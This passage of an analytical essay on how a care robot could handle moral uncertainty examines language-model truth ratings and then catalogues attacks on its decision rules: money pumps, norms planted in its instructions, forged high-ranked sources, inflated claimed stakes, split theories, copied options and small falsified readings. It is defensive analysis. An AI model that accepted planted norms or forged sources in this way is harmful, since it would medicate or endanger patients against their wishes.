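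They tested the quality of the values on two sets of 400 factual questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the larger models had a macro F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.736 with the two-question method and 0.657 when they judged each answer true or false. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 0.699 and 0.633.

The comparison favours the two-question method because it scores that method only on the cases with a definite verdict, about 59% of the total, but scores the ordinary method on all of them. A fairer test would let the ordinary method skip the 41% of cases where its confidence is lowest.

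The two-question method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long. On GPQA, the larger models took 37 seconds on average to evaluate a statement, so evaluating a thousand statements one at a time would take about ten hours. For a small set of norms, the logic itself would take far less time.

The truth values depended heavily on who made the model. In one comparison on SimpleQA, the GPT models marked 59% of statements *both* and almost none *neither*, while the Claude models marked 20% *both* and 30% *neither*. SimpleQA questions have settled answers, so a verdict of *both* reflects a fault in the model. A model may support whichever side the prompt asks about. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now and newer ones may do better, but a designer would need to test the newer ones before treating *both* as a sign of moral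 conflict.

The method looks more useful for checking a rulebook. Allen and colleagues applied it to a medical knowledge base in which people had entered 228 statements and the program had inferred another 712 from them. It marked 92 statements *both*, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The rules implied these conclusions, but the language model refuted them. The contradictions didn't spread, so the rest of the knowledge base remained usable while someone corrected the rules. A hospital could check a care robot's norms in a similar way, although Allen and colleagues tested only factual claims.

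### Degrees from a language model

Neutrosophic logic, which Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, gives each statement separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Each lies between 0 and 1, and they need not add up to 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, argue that language models should report their uncertainty in this form, because probabilities cannot distinguish ignorance from conflict. They asked four older OpenAI models to rate five statements, five times each, and got these averages:

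| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie that saves an innocent person is morally right and wrong at the same time | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| This sentence is false | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore John is tall | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

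In 66 of the 100 ratings, the three numbers added up to more than 1, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call "hyper-truth". They compare this with a baseline of 50%, which they say is the share of all possible triples that add up to more than 1. The correct share is five-sixths, or 83%, because triples that add up to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the unit cube of possible triples. So the models produced hyper-truth less often than random numbers would. Random numbers are a poor standard anyway, since the prompt described the models as experts in neutrosophic logic and stated that the numbers need not add up to 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that the result partly reflects compliance with the prompt.

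The averages also don't show the promised distinction between conflict and ignorance. The paradox, which was supposed to be a case of conflict, got almost the same ratings as the unknowable fact about the stars, which was supposed to be a case of ignorance.

The statement about lying got a high total in 19 of 20 ratings. But it contains the words "right and wrong at the same time", so a model that is unsure whether this is a real dilemma might well rate it about half true and half false. To show that the models regard lying as both right and wrong, the researchers would have had to ask separately whether it is right and whether it is wrong. Also, 20 ratings of a single sentence are weak evidence about moral dilemmas in general.

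In a second condition, the models gave probabilities for "true", "uncertain" and "false" that had to add up to 1. The average for "uncertain" fell from 0.87 to 0.48 for the statement about the stars. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache attribute the drop to the constraint, but the different wording of the prompt seems a likelier cause, since the constraint allows "uncertain" any probability up to 1. The models' ratings of falsity in the two conditions had a correlation of only 0.01 across the statements. A fuzzy controller that used such ratings as degrees of truth could make different decisions depending on how an engineer phrased the question.

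Probabilities can separate ignorance from conflict if you include the right categories. Klein and colleagues do this with four numbers that add up to 1, one each for pure belief, pure disbelief, uncertainty and conflict.

*(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency* (Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez, 2026), a follow-up paper, improves the criterion by reserving the label "direct conflict" for cases where truth and falsity alone add up to more than 1. Only the statement about lying meets this criterion on average, with a sum of 1.08. The paper also describes the earlier high totals as concentrated on paradoxes and ethical contradictions, but the paradox had the lowest rate of high totals among the five statements, at 50%.

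To combine several moral principles, the method takes the highest truth rating and the highest falsity rating that any principle gives. Adding a principle can raise these ratings but never lower them, so a longer list of principles will tend to increase the reported conflict even if it contains no deeper disagreement. The paper also reports that when three language models judged the same responses, the share with a direct conflict varied about threefold between models. It acknowledges that it does not compare these results with human judgements. Without that comparison, a designer cannot know which model's ratings to trust, if any.

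### How consistent a model should be

*Position*, a paper by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues against treating moral consistency as an unqualified good. This bears on whether a language model that supplies a robot's moral inputs should give the same answer every time. The paper distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and desirable. Its authors would let a model be inconsistent when it has recognisable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent. They think recent benchmarks that reward consistency without exception are misguided and may do harm.

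This argument is somewhat persuasive in the robot's case. A model might approve of secretly medicating a patient with severe dementia but disapprove of doing so to a patient who is merely stubborn. A benchmark that treats these as the same question would count the difference as an error, though many nurses would call it good judgement. A model that is uncertain between two moral theories may also represent that uncertainty more accurately if it does not defend the same theory every time.

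Consistency matters because people rely on it. Patients in the same situation have a claim to the same treatment, and a hospital can't approve a robot whose verdicts it can't predict. A model that contradicts itself must also be wrong at least once, unless the question has no settled answer. Inconsistency also causes practical problems when the model's output feeds a logic or a formula. If the model's credence in the autonomy theory varies from 0.45 to 0.55 across calls, a robot that acts on whichever theory has the highest credence will covertly medicate some patients and not others, with no justification for the difference.

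The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Stenseke and colleagues require a reason for each departure, and neither the order of the options nor the patient's name is a reason to change a verdict. A good benchmark would therefore vary such irrelevant details separately from morally relevant ones, and penalise a model only for changing its answer in response to the irrelevant ones. Someone would still have to decide which details are relevant, which is partly a moral question. For example, they would have to decide whether a refusal counts for less when the patient is half asleep.

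## Exploitation by trades, planted norms and extreme claims

A supplier, a relative or a hacker who wanted the care robot to make a bad decision could arrange a series of offers, add a norm to its instructions, or distort a number it relies on.

### Paying for what it already had

Suppose the doctor can't be reached, and the robot regards neither giving the covert dose nor accepting the refusal as better. It has the dose ready and plans to give it. The pharmacy offers to take the dose back at no charge, and the robot may agree, since accepting the refusal is no worse. The pharmacy then offers to sell it the same dose for £1. The robot may agree again, because £1 is too little to make either plan better than the other. It now has its original plan and £1 less, and the pharmacy can repeat the offers.

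This is a money pump, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) analyses one with the same structure. Gustafsson calls a slightly worse version of an option a "souring", and uses sourings to distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between the two plans, a £1 loss would be enough to stop it buying the dose back.

Kulicki and Trypuz's neutral system similarly distinguishes neutral from conflicting actions. Suppose another norm forbids wasting the patient's money. Adding that prohibition to a neutral action makes the action forbidden. But the covert dose is conflicting, so it already has a forbidden component, and adding another doesn't change its status. The neutral system counts conflicting actions as permitted, so the robot may still pay the £1. The realistic system would stop the trades, but only because it forbids both plans.

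How much this matters is disputed. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force you to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely. But a gap does not force the robot to do anything, since it could turn down either trade. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the pump against gaps depends on the probably false assumption that the agent won't follow a policy such as refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens likewise conclude that arguments from small improvements need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

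### Letting past choices bind later ones

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops such a policy in detail. In his example, Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone named Omega will come out, and there is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. If Alpha pays a broker about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Otherwise Alpha will spend the money on a party. Alpha cares only about Alpha, so the options have these values:

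| Option | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject the offer | 10 | −90 |
| Invest, then cancel for half the money back | 5 | −95 |

Williams calls each way of settling the vague question a "sharpening", and permits any option that is best on at least one. Alpha may therefore invest. If the broker then offers half the money back to cancel the deal, Alpha may accept, because −95 is better than −100. But investing and then cancelling is 5 points worse than rejecting the first offer, whoever Omega is.

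Williams's defence uses a scoreboard of sharpenings. Each act by Alpha removes the sharpenings on which that act was wrong, and every later act must be best on one that remains. Investing removes the sharpening on which Omega is someone else, so Alpha must refuse to cancel. Similarly, a robot that returns the dose has sided with the view that accepting the refusal is better, and on that view it should not buy the dose back.

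Adam Elga had objected to a similar rule because it changes the agent's beliefs without new evidence. Williams can reply that the scoreboard only records what the agent has done and does not change its beliefs.

Elga also devised a harder case, in which Alpha can take a few extra dollars, worth 1 point, and put off the decision for five minutes. Delaying seems obviously right, since Alpha can still invest or reject afterward. But Alpha knows that the later choice will be made at random, with even chances. If Omega is Alpha, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing now. If Omega is someone else, delaying is worth −94, less than the −90 from rejecting now. Delaying is not best on either sharpening, so the theory forbids it.

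Williams sees two stable ways out:

- Each sharpening recommends a complete plan for every situation that might arise, and the agent only has to do what some surviving plan prescribes. All these plans include the delay. The drawback is that the agent no longer decides by applying its current beliefs and desires to the options in front of it.
- The agent really makes up its mind when it acts, and assumes that it will act rationally in future. Each sharpening then predicts that Alpha will later make the choice it recommends, so delaying is worth 101 or −89 and is best on both. The drawback is that an arbitrary choice becomes a belief, and that the agent's credences about its own choices differ from the chances it knows.

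Tossing a coin gives no such protection. The toss is neutral between the sharpenings, so its result removes neither of them. An agent that invested because of a toss could still cancel at a loss. A programmer who breaks ties with a random number generator should therefore store each result as a commitment.

The defence has drawbacks even in ordinary cases. Gustafsson holds that what you should do now cannot depend on options you can no longer reach. A scoreboard conflicts with this, because two robots with the same norms and the same options may have to act differently if one of them returned a dose last week. The robot also needs a reliable memory. Someone who can restart it, or who deals with several copies that don't share a memory, can get one copy to return the dose and another to buy it.

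Someone could exploit the commitments themselves by getting the robot to treat a half-asleep gesture as a refusal of a vitamin pill, when little is at stake, and then holding it to that precedent when the medicine is insulin. To prevent this, a designer would have to decide which cases are similar enough that a decision in one should bind the robot in another.

Acting cautiously when the probabilities are unclear does not protect an agent from exploitation either. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, by Elga and Gustafsson (2026), argues that anyone averse to unclear probabilities, or attracted to them, is open to a money pump under very general conditions.

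### Whether weighing theories protects the agent

Scoring both plans on one scale closes the gap. When the doctor can't be reached, expected choiceworthiness is −6.5 for the covert dose and 5.5 for accepting the refusal, so the robot would return the dose and not buy it back at any price.

Some other methods that use credences are also vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose the robot always picks the option most likely to be right, and three equally probable theories rank three care plans as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, each with probability 2/3. A robot with plan A would pay a little to switch to C, then to B, and then back to A.

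*Money-Pump Arguments* gives another pump, which shows that looking ahead does not protect the robot. The robot has plan A, and a seller asks for a small fee to let it keep A. If the robot refuses, the seller will offer to swap A for B, and if it refuses that, to swap A for C. The robot reasons backwards from the last swap, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and the robot prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Since refusing the fee would lead to B, and the robot would rather pay and keep A, it pays the fee even though it already had A.

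My Favourite Theory avoids this pump as long as the favourite theory does, but Gustafsson found a related fault in it. Suppose the robot has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. It does not know which. It will then face this choice:

| Option | Score on the theory the argument favours | Score on the other theory |
|---|---|---|
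| Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires the bold option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is correct, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the robot can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's standards. The same holds for the second theory. Always choosing the safe option would score 4 on both. So the robot can tell before reading the argument that its policy is worse according to every theory it takes seriously.

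Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which the robot's options don't depend on which theory the argument supports, since that dependence may seem contrived. The policy still loses, by 5.3 to 6. The rescaling from 0 to 1 that Hughes and Nguyen propose, the Borda rule and variance normalisation all have the same fault. With two options and two theories that disagree, they choose the option that is better on the more probable theory, however much is at stake on the other.

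Expected choiceworthiness avoids the fault as long as the exchange rate between the theories never changes. With a rate of one to one, the bold option scores 3.4 and the safe one 4, so the robot chooses the safe one. Even an arbitrary rate works if it is fixed, which is perhaps the best practical argument for choosing one and writing it down. If the robot asks a language model for a new rate in each case, and the model more than doubles the weight of whichever theory the latest argument supported, the robot will choose the bold option both times.

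The robot could also choose a plan before reading the argument and stick to that plan afterwards. Gustafsson objects that the robot would then be ignoring moral evidence, and that there is no reason to privilege its earlier point of view.

Anyone who can control a long series of offers to a care robot can probably also lie to it, which takes less planning. None of the protections against money pumps help against lies.

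### One planted norm

Suppose an attacker adds a single norm to the robot's instructions. The definitions of the logics determine what happens next:

| Logic | Planted duty to do something forbidden | Planted ban on something obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Everything becomes obligatory | Everything becomes obligatory |
| Paraconsistent logic | The action is obligatory and forbidden | The action is obligatory and forbidden |
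| Pessimistic system | The action stays forbidden | The action becomes forbidden |
| Optimistic system | The action becomes obligatory | The action stays obligatory |
| Neutral system | The action becomes permitted | The action is no longer obligatory |
| Realistic system | The action is obligatory and forbidden | The action is obligatory and forbidden |

In standard deontic logic, an attacker can make everything obligatory with a single self-contradictory norm, such as "Open the door and keep it shut," without needing an existing norm to contradict. Everything is then also forbidden, because leaving any action undone is obligatory too. A planner that carries out obligations might do anything, while one that avoids forbidden actions would do nothing. A consistency check will detect the attack as soon as the norm arrives, but it won't show which of the conflicting norms is false.

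A paraconsistent logic stops a contradiction created by a planted norm from spreading to unrelated conclusions. This protects against an attacker who wants to cause general chaos, but not against one who targets a specific action. For example, if a machine is required to give a patient insulin, a planted order to withhold it makes giving the insulin both required and forbidden.

Adaptive logics also allow a less obvious attack. The robot's duty to write the refusal in the log depends on N3, which rules out the alternative of telling the daughter. Suppose someone plants the statement that the robot may tell the nurse, the daughter or the neighbour. This contradicts N3 without showing which person is the exception. Under the reliability strategy, the robot stops relying on N3 for all three and no longer has a duty to write in the log. A longer list of names would put more of its conclusions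 in doubt. The minimal abnormality strategy limits this effect by assuming only one exception, but that exception might be the daughter, so the robot still loses the duty.

In the pessimistic system, any planted ban blocks the action it names. It can also create a duty, because the complement of a forbidden action is obligatory. If an existing norm requires the robot to lock the front door at night, a planted ban on locking it makes not locking it obligatory. In the optimistic system, any planted duty makes the action permissible, so the robot may flood the bathroom if anyone has told it to. The pessimistic system is safer for actions such as flooding, where doing nothing is harmless, but not for giving insulin, where doing nothing can cause harm.

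None of the six protects the robot from a planted duty to do something its norms don't cover. For example, if no norm covers reading out the door code to callers, a single planted instruction makes it obligatory.

With weighted norms, the attacker's success depends on the weights. When the doctor is out of reach, accepting the refusal has a penalty of 3 and the covert dose has a penalty of 5. Three planted norms in favour of the dose, each with a weight of 1, raise the penalty for accepting the refusal to 6, so the robot gives the covert dose. Strict levels would block this attack, but a single norm planted at the top level would then be enough to change the robot's decision.

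#### Attacks on the ranking

Ranking the sources of norms protects the robot from a norm planted in a low-ranked source if a higher-ranked source contradicts it. An attacker's obvious next step is to forge a norm from a high-ranked source or change the ranking.

Glavaničová and Pascucci's merging rule lets a higher source prevail even when that source is neutral, so someone could erase every norm in the lower sources by registering a blank document as the highest source.

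Designers can also authenticate sources, for example by requiring a digital signature on every instruction. A signature shows who issued a norm but not whether the norm is good, so a careless or dishonest employee with a valid key can still plant a bad one. Authentication also favours people who issue formal instructions, such as a care company that signs its handbook, over a patient who says "no" from her bed. A robot that ignores unsigned instructions would ignore her refusal. Designers would therefore need to let some unsigned instructions through, perhaps only those that tell the robot to stop.

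The norms or the scores might come from language models, which can sometimes change their moral verdicts in response to a good or bad argument.

### Inflated stakes

Because expected choiceworthiness is fanatical, an attacker can control its ranking of options by planting a theory with enormous scores. The proof by Szabo and colleagues uses theories in which the scores of any two options are far apart. If the smallest gap is big enough, the planted theory determines the whole ranking.

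Maximin judges each option by its worst score under any theory. Planted threats can therefore change its choice, but planted promises cannot, because a theory that scores every option very highly never supplies the worst score.

The simplest defence is to limit the scores. Suppose the designer allows only scores from −20 to 20. Calling the doctor is ahead of accepting the refusal by 0.95. The strongest planted theory would score calling at −20 and accepting the refusal at 20, and it would need a credence of about 2.3% to reverse the ranking.

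But the limit also applies to honest scores. An overdose that kills one patient and a fire that kills thirty would both score −20, so the scores would give the robot no reason to prevent the fire first.

A designer who uses the trimmed mean should set the trimming level above the largest credence an attacker could plausibly obtain, although a higher level also excludes larger honest minorities. If the credences represent shares of public opinion, as in Szabo and Modgil's work, an attacker can raise them with fake survey responses. Checking respondents' identities would help, but people may be less frank about moral questions when they are not anonymous.

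A designer could instead limit the robot to a fixed list of theories with fixed credences. This blocks planted theories completely, but the robot can never learn from a new moral argument. Gustafsson raises a similar objection to sticking to an early plan.

### Splitting theories and copying options

Under My Favourite Theory, an attacker can defeat the most probable theory by dividing it into versions. If every listed theory gets equal weight, an attacker can instead strengthen a favoured theory by listing it several times. Suppose the doctor is out of reach and the robot gives equal credence to every theory on its list. With one welfare theory and one autonomy theory, the covert dose scores −5 and accepting the refusal scores 5. If someone enters the welfare theory in four versions, its share of the credence rises to 80%. The covert dose then scores 4 and accepting the refusal scores 2.

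The usual defence is to merge versions of the same theory. Gustafsson argues that critics of My Favourite Theory have no independent objection here. If the versions obviously belong together, some principle must group them, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If they don't, he thinks the critics must be relying on the rule of picking the option most likely to be right, which has its own money pump.

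This reply seems fair for a philosopher thinking alone, but it is less reassuring when someone is trying to cheat. An attacker can prevent the merger that he and Torpman suggested by making the versions disagree about one case that could conceivably arise. Expected choiceworthiness needs no merger, as long as the new versions split the original theory's credence between them.

Methods that depend on the list of options have a similar weakness. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, D, which is to give the medicine covertly and spill some of the tea. Both theories rank it just below A. The Borda scores change as follows:

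| Option | Total with three options | Total with D added |
|---|---|---|
| A: give the medicine covertly | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| B: accept the refusal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C: accept the refusal and call the doctor | 0 | 0.1 |
| D: give the medicine covertly and spill some tea | – | −1.2 |

Adding option D, a clumsier way to medicate the patient covertly, makes the robot choose A, the original covert method. The welfare theory ranks A and D above B and C, so adding D widens A's lead over them. The autonomy theory ranks A and D at the bottom, but it puts A above D, so A is no longer last.

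Gustafsson notes that variance normalisation is also sensitive to duplicates of an option, even in a version that weights the options. A designer could remove near-copies before scoring, but would have to decide how much two options must differ to count as separate.

### Bargaining and small distortions

The moral parliament is vulnerable to delegates who misrepresent their theory. Suppose the autonomy delegates report a score of −5 for calling the doctor, instead of 6. This is below the −3.5 they expect from the lottery, so no compromise seems possible and every delegate votes for their favourite option. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the 55 autonomy delegates get B, which is worth 10 to them.

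Delegates would also stop compromising if they learned there is no lottery, much as Ecoffet and Lehman's voting programs did not compromise with an opponent they knew. A designer can prevent misreporting by fixing each theory's scores before bargaining starts and keeping them out of the delegates' control. But the designer then needs a full table of scores, and the parliament was appealing partly because it avoided arguments about scores.

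A fuzzy controller can be manipulated with a much smaller lie. With the original curves, if the nurse reports a harm rating of 5.9 instead of 6.5, the output falls from 0.54 to 0.49 and the robot withholds the dose. Coaching the patient to score 18 instead of 16 on the test would have the same effect. Neither method requires changing the curves or the threshold, and neither altered value would look suspicious in a log.

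The designer could make the robot give the dose only if the output is at least 0.6 and decide to withhold it only if the output is at most 0.4. Someone who wants the dose withheld then has to tell a bigger lie, by reporting a rating of 5 or less. But every rating between 5 and 7.5 now leaves the robot undecided, so it will call the doctor much more often. There are also two thresholds where a small lie can change the result.

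The table below lists these attacks. "Proof" means a published theorem or derivation, "experiment" means a result from trained programs, and "example" means a consequence worked out for the care robot.

| Attack | Works against | Approaches or defences that resist it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an option and selling it back | Neutral verdicts and incomparable options | Fixed scores; a record of past choices | Example |
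| A cycle of trades | Picking the option most likely to be right | Expected choiceworthiness | Proof |
| A new argument before a choice | My Favourite Theory, Borda rule, variance normalisation | Expected choiceworthiness with fixed exchange rates | Proof |
| A planted contradiction | Standard deontic logic | Paraconsistent logic, outside the disputed action | Proof |
| A planted ban | Pessimistic system | Optimistic system; ranked sources | Example |
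| A planted duty | Optimistic and neutral systems | Pessimistic system, if a ban exists; ranked sources | Example |
| A forged source | Ranked sources | Authentication | Example |
| An enormous claimed stake | Expected choiceworthiness, maximin | Highest median; trimmed mean, up to its limit | Proof |
| Splitting a theory | My Favourite Theory; one vote per theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Example |
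| Copying an option | Borda rule, variance normalisation | Expected choiceworthiness | Example |
| Misreporting scores in a negotiation | Moral parliament | Scores fixed in advance | Example |
| Strategic voting against a known opponent | Nash voting | Uncertainty about the opponent, in part | Experiment |
| A slightly false reading | Fuzzy thresholds | A wider margin | Example |
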